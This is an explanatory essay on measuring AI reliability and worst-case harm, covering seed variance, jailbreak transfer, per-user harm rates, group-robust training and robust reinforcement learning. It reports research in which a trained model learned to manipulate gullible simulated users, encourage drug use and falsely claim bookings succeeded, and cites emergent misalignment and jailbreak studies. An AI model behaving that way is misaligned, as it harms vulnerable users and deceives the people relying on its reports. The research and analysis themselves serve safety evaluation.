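Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that consistency should have its own score. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks: 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped another 24 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Each model did each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting.

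Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, the match between an agent's confidence and its results, and safety. The formula for outcome consistency is

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 on that task, and so does an agent that fails in all five. Four successes in five give 0.36, as does one success in five. The score therefore measures repeatability alone, and an agent that reliably does the wrong thing gets full marks.

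Using five runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score zero, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and its expected score is 0.2.

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for every model, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

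The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because high scores elsewhere could offset the poor safety of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a separate constraint that an agent must meet.

Their safety score has a similar weakness, however:

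safety = 1 − (chance of a violation) × (mean severity of violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one, so an agent that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a minor one on 4% of tasks. Keeping safety out of the overall average prevents trade-offs with other qualities, but the safety score is still a mean. The separate counts of violations by severity, which Rabanser and colleagues also publish for the airline tasks, are more useful for spotting rare serious harm.

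### Training the same model again

Reinforcement learning researchers had to deal with training seeds well before language models became common. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Chan, Fishman and colleagues separated three kinds of variation: over time within one training run, between training runs, and between repeated uses of one finished system. For each kind, they measured the ordinary spread and the average in the tail.

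In the same year, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described a problem they called underspecification. Many different models can fit the training data and do equally well on an ordinary test, so a good score doesn't show which of them the developer has. The training seed partly determines which one training produces, and the models may behave differently under conditions the test didn't cover, such as medical images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

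*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model with two reward schemes, using three seeds for each, and measured how strongly its behaviour depended on its written reasoning. Under the scheme that rewarded accuracy, the three results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reported an effect in either direction.

Safety test results vary in the same way after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless question-and-answer data, five times for each combination of model and dataset. They then sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply more often in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case,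 the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Sampling noise probably explains only part of this difference, since noise alone would typically spread five such results over less than five percentage points.

A seed can also determine whether a study finds an effect. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for it in 12 open models with two seeds each. It appeared with both seeds in two models and with only the second seed in three more. The study would therefore have reported emergent misalignment in two models if it had used only the first seed, and in five if it had used only the second.

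Those counts make the seeds look more different than they were. Compared with fine-tuning on secure code, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on insecure code lowered its alignment score by 0.99 points out of ten with the first seed and 2.06 with the second. Only the second drop was statistically significant, but the first is hardly evidence of safety. Schreiber and Goldstein's headline figure counts only the two models affected with both seeds, which is sensible for identifying a dependable effect. But a developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning could produce a malicious model should count all five.

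Differences between seeds are sometimes small. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between seeds, but the rate of needless refusals differed by up to 8. Two seeds can easily give similar results by chance, so this is only modest evidence that the rate of unsafe answers is stable across seeds.

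### Different runs, different jailbreaks

The largest of these experiments varied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took models pretrained on 25 different text collections, with three pretraining runs for each. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each of the 150 then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

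For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' failure rates on individual prompts, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts caused failures in both models, to the same relative degree.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Best attack on one is also best on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text and pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% |
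| Text only | 0.811 | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – |

Repeating pretraining on the same text changed which prompts worked almost as much as pretraining on different text. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with its original seed, the new model correlated with the old one only slightly more than models trained with different seeds correlated with each other, apparently because tiny hardware differences had grown during training. A "training seed" in a safety claim therefore has to cover everything that varies between runs, and recording the seed number doesn't guarantee the same model.

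A developer who retrains a model on the same data should thus test it again for jailbreaks instead of relying on the old results. Old attacks can still work, though. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model still worked about 93% as often on another model pretrained on the same text. An attacker could therefore reuse a good collection of jailbreaks with little loss, but a developer who had fixed only the prompts on an old list could miss new ones.

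Average failure rates also varied between runs. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of text collections using one model from each, and 23.4% of these comparisons reversed the order found with the full set of models. A single model's average typically differed from its collection's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the collections differed from one another. Training three base models reduced this error to 2.0 points, as the variance formula predicts.

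All 150 models had a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The pattern was similar at two smaller sizes, but it is unknown whether it holds for much larger models. The automated judge also missed many refusals, although the difference between runs remained when people labelled a sample of the answers.

### Can a few seeds show the worst case?

The worst score across seeds tends to fall as researchers add runs, even when the method stays the same. If safety scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of three scores will be about 76 on average, the lowest of ten about 72 and the lowest of 100 about 67. A team that trains ten models would therefore usually look worse than one that trains three with the same method, despite testing more thoroughly.

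Worst-at-k avoids this drift if everyone uses the same k. A team with ten runs can estimate the expected worst of three by averaging the worst result from every possible group of three, so extra runs make the estimate more precise instead of lower. A tail average also stabilizes as runs accumulate, but with only five runs, the worst 20% is a single run, so the tail average is just the minimum.

Noise is harder to remove. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents download records from a simulated database with deliberate faults, clean the records and submit them. Each model did five tasks with ten seeds, which also controlled the simulated data and faults. A perfect submission scored 1.

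| Model | Mean | Mean of worst 20% of runs | Worst run | Runs scoring at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.00 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 60% |

The two models have almost the same mean score. Haiku has a better tail average and a far better worst run, while GPT-5 more often produces a very good result. But GPT-5's worst score, a zero, seems to come from a single run out of 50. Its ten worst runs all scored below 0.9 and average 0.720, which rules out a second zero because the other eight would have to average 0.9. If such a run has a 2% chance of occurring, a repeat of the experiment would have a 36% chance of containing none, and GPT-5's worst score would then probably be much closer to Haiku's.

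A low minimum can still point to a real fault. GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by mean score, but its worst score was also zero. Zhang and colleagues ran one of its failing tasks 30 times and got 14 successes and 16 failures. The successes were exactly the runs in which the model tried a different page number when requesting data. The zeros came from a specific gap in how the model recovers from errors, which a developer could try to fix.

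The objection therefore applies to using the minimum as an estimate of how bad things can get, but not to looking at the worst run. One bad training run proves that a method can produce a bad model, but showing that it rarely does takes many good runs. If five independent runs all produce safe models, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the method fails less than 45% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 safe runs. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip, so 299 runs would take about 4.5 million hours. Sampling another 299 answers from a finished model takes very little computing by comparison.

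## Users: the population average and the person most at risk

Whether anyone notices that a product keeps failing the same few people depends partly on what its harm rate counts. Suppose each of a chatbot's 10,000 users has ten conversations a week, with ten messages in each. Every week, ten users each have one conversation that contains five harmful answers.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
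| Per message | 50 of 1,000,000 | 0.005% |
| Per conversation | 10 of 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Per user-week (one user's activity in one week) | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Per user over a year, if the same ten people are affected every week | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Per user over a year, if ten new people are affected every week | 520 of 10,000 | 5.2% |

The highest of these rates is about 1,000 times the lowest. The weekly figures are the same whether ten people have 52 bad weeks each or 520 people have one each, so only records that follow users from week to week can distinguish the two cases.

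A rate per message converts to a rate per user as follows:

share of users affected = share of messages affected × (messages per user) / (affected messages per affected user)

In the example, the share of users affected is 0.005% × 100 / 5, or 0.1%. The divisor, 5, is the number of harmful answers per affected user, so it measures how concentrated the harm is. If that number rises while the rate of harmful answers per message stays the same, the share of users affected falls, which looks like an improvement.

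### Small percentages of a very large population

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives only percentages, per user-week and per message. The headcounts in the table assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Windows Central used in *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages | Implied people per week |
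|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The user rate for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

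For psychosis and mania, the user rate is seven times the message rate. By the conversion formula, an affected user sent about a seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sent in total. This estimate is very approximate because of rounding, and the true user rate could be from about 4 to 15 times the message rate.

OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false alarms. A user's chance of being wrongly flagged grows with each message, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each try. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages in a week, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania.

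These are also counts of people who may be in distress, many of whom would be in distress without ChatGPT. To count the people ChatGPT failed, we would need to know how often they got a bad answer. OpenAI estimated that an update cut substandard answers in such conversations by 65% in real traffic, but didn't publish the starting rate. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so we can't apply the 8% failure rate to 560,000 people and conclude that the model fails 45,000 of them a week.

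In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. If the earlier rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Newer figures for Anthropic's Claude are per conversation rather than per user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for example because the model confirmed a delusion, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper estimated that these rates would mean 76,000 conversations of the first kind and 300,000 of the second each day.

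The 0.076% measures how the model behaved in a conversation, whereas OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% measures a user's state during a week. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues saw only single transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether 76,000 conversations would involve 76,000 people or far fewer who kept coming back.

The overall rate depends on the mix of conversation topics. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

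Clinical evidence also suggests that harm is concentrated among some users. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reported that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Estimating the risk to such patients would require knowing how many of them use chatbots without harm, which this figure doesn't show.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

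Training can create this kind of concentration. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-tuned model, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, another language model produced their ratings, and training made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

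When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use in therapy-style chats and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking tool had returned an error.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. They called these users "gameable" and gave them background details that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the background details didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

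Vulnerable users are at risk here even though they are a small share of users, because the model can distinguish them from everyone else. If it had to treat all users alike, encouraging drug use would please 2% of them and displease 98%, so its average rating would fall. A model that recognizes the 2% can encourage drug use only with them, which raises their ratings without lowering anyone else's. Training on the average rating therefore rewards this behavior.

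Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as it had before training, probably because they contain almost none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Even a test that sampled users in the same proportions as in training would have shown a rise in harmful answers of at most two percentage points.

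Two countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying about bookings to trying to talk users out of travelling.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show that any commercial chatbot does this. But Sharma and colleagues found one of the conditions for it in real data, where conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline.

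### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who knows which groups are at risk can train for the worst-off group instead of the average. The classic method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the two objectives are

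ordinary training: minimize over θ the mean loss over all examples

group DRO: minimize over θ the maximum, over groups g, of the mean loss in group g

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and updates the model on the weighted losses. Every training example needs a group label, but the finished model can be used without group labels.

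In one test, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In another test, a model had to identify the hair colour of celebrities, and blond men were the rare group. In the third, a model had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and a word like "never" was a misleading clue.

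| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 91.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

The group DRO results come from models that Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early. Without early stopping or a similar restraint, group DRO did little or nothing for the worst group on the hair-colour and sentence-pair tasks. A large network can memorize its training data, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves little for group DRO to improve. Early stopping also explains part of the drop in average accuracy, since ordinary models that were also stopped early had an average accuracy only 0.6 to 2.8 points higher than group DRO's.

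Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Standard RLHF averages people's preferences by training a single reward model on everyone's choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* proves a lower bound on the resulting loss to a group, and this bound rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

Researchers measured how often a single reward model predicted which of two answers a simulated user would prefer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

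| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The last column, calculated here from the other two, is what a developer would see by averaging over users. It is slightly higher at 10:1 than at 1:1, even though accuracy for the minority falls from 70% to below chance.

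MaxMin-RLHF first sorts people into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains the language model on

maximize over π the minimum, over groups u, of { mean of r_u(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Here π is the language model, r_u is group u's reward model, and the last term penalizes drifting too far from the original model π_ref. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and updates the language model to raise that score.

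In one experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. Three larger experiments each used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users. The minority preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original model's 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% or 46% for models trained with standard RLHF at a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority. The majority's preference rate was at most about one percentage point lower for the MaxMin model than for any of the standard models, a difference well within the noise of a 50-prompt test.

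The MaxMin model seems to have learned from evenly split groups, so the 1:1 models are a fairer comparison. Its advantage for the second group shrinks to between two and eight points against those models.

MaxMin-RLHF also optimizes for what people reward, which may differ from what is good for them. The gameable users that Williams and colleagues describe could easily end up as a separate group. If a model gave them sound advice, they would give it low ratings, and the algorithm would then train it to please them.

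### People whom every system fails

A person failed by one product can try another, but that doesn't help if every product fails them. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates. Each company's error rate is 20% no matter which candidates it rejects. But if all three reject the same two people, those two get no job offers, while if the three pairs don't overlap, everyone gets at least two.

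Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) had proposed a measure of this overlap in *Picking on the Same Person*:

overlap = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

The denominator is the share of people that all the systems would be expected to fail if they failed independently. For the three companies it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The overlap is therefore 25 (20% divided by 0.8%) when all three reject the same two people, and zero when they reject different pairs.

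Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven datasets, with three systems for each. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows three of the datasets, with the expected rates calculated from the published error rates.

| Dataset | Error rate of the best system | All three fail, expected | All three fail, observed |
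|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

The best system was right on 98% of spoken commands, but over half of its errors were on recordings that the other two systems also got wrong.

Improving one system did little for the cases that all three systems got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the errors that system could have fixed but only about 10% of its gains. One Amazon update fixed 78 of these joint failures and created 78 new ones.

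Systems may fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. Toups and colleagues found partial support for this explanation. Joint failures on photographs of faces were more common when human labellers disagreed about the expression, but they also occurred when the labellers fully agreed. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of all cases were around 3.5 times as hard as average. Whether the cause is difficulty or a shared weakness, a person with an unusual accent cannot use voice control if every system fails to recognise their speech.

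Shared training data may also cause different models to fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same examples usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different samples from the same source. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, and for images it reduced the overlap in failures.

The commercial systems date from 2020 to 2022, but language models also share errors. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared what GPT, Gemini and Claude presented as important in nine countries' cultures with what people there considered important. The correlation between any two models' errors was about 0.97, so someone who asked a second chatbot would usually get the same distortion.

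### The dispute over worst-group targets

Critics of worst-group targets point out that the result depends on who defines the groups. Suppose a product has equal numbers of young women, young men, old women and old men as users, and it fails 20% of the young women and old men but none of the others. Women, men, young people and old people all have a failure rate of 10%, so a check by sex or by age shows no difference. Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in US census data, where overlap was close to the level expected by chance for racial groups but higher for individuals.

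Defenders of averaging by group can reply that an overall average also relies on a grouping, a single group containing everybody, and that almost any division reveals more. Finer groups would expose the problem in the example.

But dividing users more finely leaves fewer people in each group, and small samples are noisy. If a product fails five of 50 people in a group, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Small groups also cause problems in training. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' bird models, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group's labels are full of errors, group DRO may concentrate on fitting those errors.

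Developers can reduce the noise by collecting more data from small groups. Sagawa and colleagues also proposed adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes, so that training gives small groups more weight. If the data can't rule out a 22% failure rate for some group, that is a reason to doubt the claim that the product is safe for them.

The hardest objection to answer is that everyone else gets worse results. In the hair-colour test, blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs. On 10,000 photographs with the same mix, a model trained with group DRO would make about 40 fewer mistakes on blond men than one trained the ordinary way, but about 340 more on everyone else, so someone who counts every mistake equally should prefer ordinary training.

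Defenders would say that some mistakes matter more than others. A model trained the ordinary way misclassifies blond men 59% of the time, while under group DRO no group's error rate exceeds 12%. When failures repeatedly affect the same people, harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Toups and colleagues argue that getting a first job offer usually matters far more than getting a second.

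A critic could accept this and still prefer an average that gives more weight to severe or repeated harm. That works if people can agree on the weights, such as how many unhelpful answers are as bad as one suicide that a model encouraged. Even then, harm to a small enough group barely affects the average.

A cap on each group's harm avoids part of this problem. The developer minimizes average harm while keeping every group's rate within a stated limit, much as some pollution and radiation rules limit the risk to the most exposed person. Someone still has to choose the limit, but the majority gives up only what is needed to meet it. The cap should apply to the top of the plausible range for each group's failure rate, because a group of 50 with no observed failures could still have a true rate of nearly 6%.

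## Environments: training and testing for the average or the worst setting

A developer needs a list of user groups to limit the harm to each one, and can usually write that list, but settings are harder to list. A delivery robot may encounter ice, roadworks, a broken traffic light or all three at once, so developers often build a simulator that generates settings and train the robot in those. They then have to choose whether to train for the average setting or the worst one.

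In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent tries actions and receives rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, to increase its total reward, called the return.

The usual way to train across many settings is domain randomization. Each practice run takes place in a freshly drawn setting, perhaps with a slippery floor or a heavier load, and training maximizes the mean return over the draws. A robust Markov decision process maximizes the return in the worst setting instead. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task: its states, actions and rewards, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another.)

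domain randomization: maximize over π the mean of V(π, θ), for θ drawn from Λ

robust Markov decision process: maximize over π the minimum of V(π, θ), for θ in U

V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in setting θ. The simulator draws settings from the distribution Λ, and the method takes the worst case over a set of settings U, called the uncertainty set. Higher returns are better, so the worst case is now a minimum. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

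The average-case and worst-case objectives both average over chance within each environment. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the robust objective as the lowest expected return across a set of environments. A robust agent can therefore still have a disastrous run in an environment where it does well on average.

As with rare prompts and small groups of users, a rare setting barely affects the mean, so an agent trained with domain randomization may fail in it. But the robust objective depends only on the worst setting in U, so one unrealistic setting, such as a frictionless floor, can determine the whole policy.

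### One bad setting, or a new one at every step

Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published the classic method for solving robust problems in 2005. It adapts the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action there plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The robust version, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives it, adds a minimum:

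V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) }

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is a possible next state, and U(s, a) is the set of probabilities an imagined adversary may choose from at that step. To solve the equation, an algorithm starts from a guess for every V(s) and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, a hundred passes reduce it to under 0.003% of its starting size.

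The equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is valid only if the adversary can choose independently for each one, a property called rectangularity. Many real settings lack this property, because whatever makes one step difficult may make another easy.

Suppose a robot must cross two bridges to deliver a parcel. A north wind gives it a 50% chance of falling off the first bridge and doesn't affect the second, while a south wind does the reverse. A delivery is worth 1 and there is no discounting. The robot can instead leave the parcel at a depot before the first bridge, which is worth 0.4.

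| | Gets over first bridge | Gets over second bridge | Delivers the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| North wind all day | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| South wind all day | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Adversary picks the wind at each bridge | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If the adversary has to fix one wind for the whole trip, crossing is worth 0.5 and beats the depot. If it can pick a new wind at each bridge, the robust Bellman equation gives the second bridge a value of 0.5 and crossing from the first a value of 0.25. The robot then uses the depot, although crossing is the better plan because the wind never changes during a trip.

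Assuming an adversary that can change the setting at every step is more pessimistic than assuming a fixed setting, and whether it makes sense depends on the deployment. A car's worn brakes stay worn for the whole drive, so a fixed setting is the better model. An agent that reads web pages from unrelated strangers could meet a new attack on each page, so the step-by-step adversary is realistic in that case.

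Rectangularity makes the computation manageable because the worst case from the second bridge onward is a single number, however the robot got there. With 50 bridges and two possible winds at each, the adversary can choose from about 10^15 combinations, but solving the equation takes only two comparisons per bridge, or 100 in all. When one wind must last all day, the worst case at the second bridge depends on the wind at the first, so the robot can't plan for each bridge separately. Two winds are few enough to check one by one, but when many states are linked in complicated ways, the problem is strongly NP-hard, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). This means no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

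*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a Bellman equation works for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only when the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even rectangular transition probabilities don't make the problem tractable if the costs are linked across states. Finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the adversary picks one cost function for the whole task from a finite list.

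Under a weaker form of rectangularity, the adversary chooses once per state, before it sees the agent's action. For example, suppose a flood blocks exactly one of two roads at a fork. An adversary that sees the robot's action first blocks whichever road the robot takes. If the adversary has to choose first, a robot that tosses a coin gets through half the time, much as shuffling helped in the search for a prize in ten boxes. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that in robust problems, every optimal policy may be random.

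The robust Bellman equation also doesn't account for what the agent could learn as it acts. If the wind pushed the robot hard on the first bridge, the robot could infer that the second should be safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that plan for the lowest expected return their beliefs allow and update those beliefs as they get new evidence.

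For large problems, developers often can't write down an uncertainty set. They can instead train a second agent to disturb the first, a method that Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), methods with an explicit set give exact worst-case guarantees, but only for problems small enough to list in a table. A learned adversary can handle continuous control, such as a robot's movements, but provides no formal guarantee. The first agent is then trained only against the worst disturbances that its adversary found, and there may be worse ones.

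### Between the average and the worst

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes that the environment is out to defeat the agent, and lists methods that restrict attention to a quantile of the uncertainty set. Two other compromises are the tail average and minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what the agent achieves in a setting and the best that any policy could achieve there:

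regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

minimax regret: minimize over π the maximum of regret(π, θ), for θ in U

In this invented example, a delivery robot has three possible plans, and the numbers are returns.

| Setting | Share of days | Drive fast | Drive carefully | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Wet | 9% | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Flooded | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Mean return** | | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1 |
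| **Worst return** | | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average over the worst 10% of days** | | 0 | 6.3 | 1 |
| **Largest regret** | | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The mean favours driving fast, and the worst return favours never leaving the garage. The tail average and minimax regret both favour driving carefully, but the tail average depends on how common each setting is. If it flooded on 10% of days instead of 1%, the worst tenth of days would all be floods, and the tail average would favour staying parked. Minimax regret would still favour careful driving, because it ignores probabilities and depends only on how much the robot loses by not having the ideal plan.

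EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains for the tail average. The algorithm draws a batch of simulated settings, runs the current policy once in each, and sorts the runs by return. It then updates the policy using only the worst runs, such as the bottom 10%, and repeats. Using all the runs is ordinary domain randomization, and using a smaller fraction brings the method closer to worst-case training.

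With only one run per setting, however, some of the worst runs result from bad luck rather than a difficult setting, as with the worst conversations in a pool. More runs in each setting would reduce this problem but take more simulation time.

An agent can do well on minimax regret and still be unsafe. In the flooded setting, driving carefully has a regret of only 1 because no plan achieves much there. If every available policy would injure someone in a setting, they could all have zero regret, and the agent would pass. Low regret means only that the agent does about as well as possible in a setting, so the developer must still decide whether to send it there.

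### The mouse that ran to the corner

Rare settings can also determine what goal an agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. Most training mazes had the cheese in the top-left corner, and in those mazes going to the corner earned the same reward as going to the cheese. A mouse that learned to go to the corner would navigate new mazes skilfully but miss the cheese whenever it was somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

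Only mazes with the cheese away from the corner can distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that always runs to the corner. Suppose these mazes make up 1% of training and the return from each maze is at most 1. The mouse that runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 of mean return. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best mean, it may end with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that if the settings that reveal a wrong goal are no more common than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy that pursues that goal can count as good enough. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a policy.

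An ordinary test would probably miss the problem too, since the mouse's average score would be about 99% of the best possible.

In theory, minimax regret rules this out. The ideal mouse sees the whole maze and has zero regret in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of that, regret is at most 0.01 in every maze in the set, including any that become common after release. A mouse that ignored the cheese would have high regret in the revealing mazes, even if they almost never came up. The guarantee is slightly weaker when the agent can't see the whole setting, and it doesn't cover settings outside the set.

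Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze on a 15-by-15 grid. In the second kind, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so the mouse could learn to seek the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes usually had three keys and ten chests, so every key was useful. The revealing mazes had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that had learned to hoard keys would waste time collecting extra ones. They varied the share of revealing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested each trained mouse on 256 revealing mazes.

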